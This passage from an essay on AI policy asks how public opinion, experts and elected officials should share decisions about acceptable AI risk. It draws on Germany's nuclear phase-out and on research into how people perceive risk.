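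People may also respond more to vivid dangers than to large ones. Germany already planned to phase out nuclear power, but in 2010 its government extended the life of its reactors. After the Fukushima accident in Japan the next year, amid strong public opposition to nuclear power, the government reversed the extension and closed eight reactors within months. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that the phase-out caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly from air pollution, because coal replaced much of the lost power. A government that halted AI after a frightening but minor incident could delay medical advances, and polls would not identify the people who would have benefited.

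Experts can estimate the chance that an AI system will cause a catastrophe, but their expertise gives them no special authority to decide what chance is worth taking, who should bear the risk, or who should benefit. The psychologist Paul Slovic found that when ordinary people judge risks, they consider factors that estimates of expected deaths leave out, such as whether people chose the risk and whether it could cause a catastrophe. These are legitimate considerations when a few companies impose a risk on everyone.

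Leaving AI policy to officials doesn't guarantee informed decisions either. In Hatz and colleagues' surveys, 52% of local officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. Many of the people who know most about advanced systems work for the companies that sell them. Public opinion can act as a check on both groups, even if it is a poor source of technical standards.

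In practice, the roles of voters and evaluators are hard to separate. Voters can say that developers should have to show a system is safe before releasing it, and evaluators can judge whether a test would detect a dangerous ability. But someone also has to decide what counts as passing, for example whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is acceptable, and that requires both a technical estimate and a value judgement. No pollster in 2026 seems to have asked about such a threshold in a way that would give a reliable answer. Elected officials will have to set it, and voters can remove them if they choose badly, provided the damage leaves time for another election.
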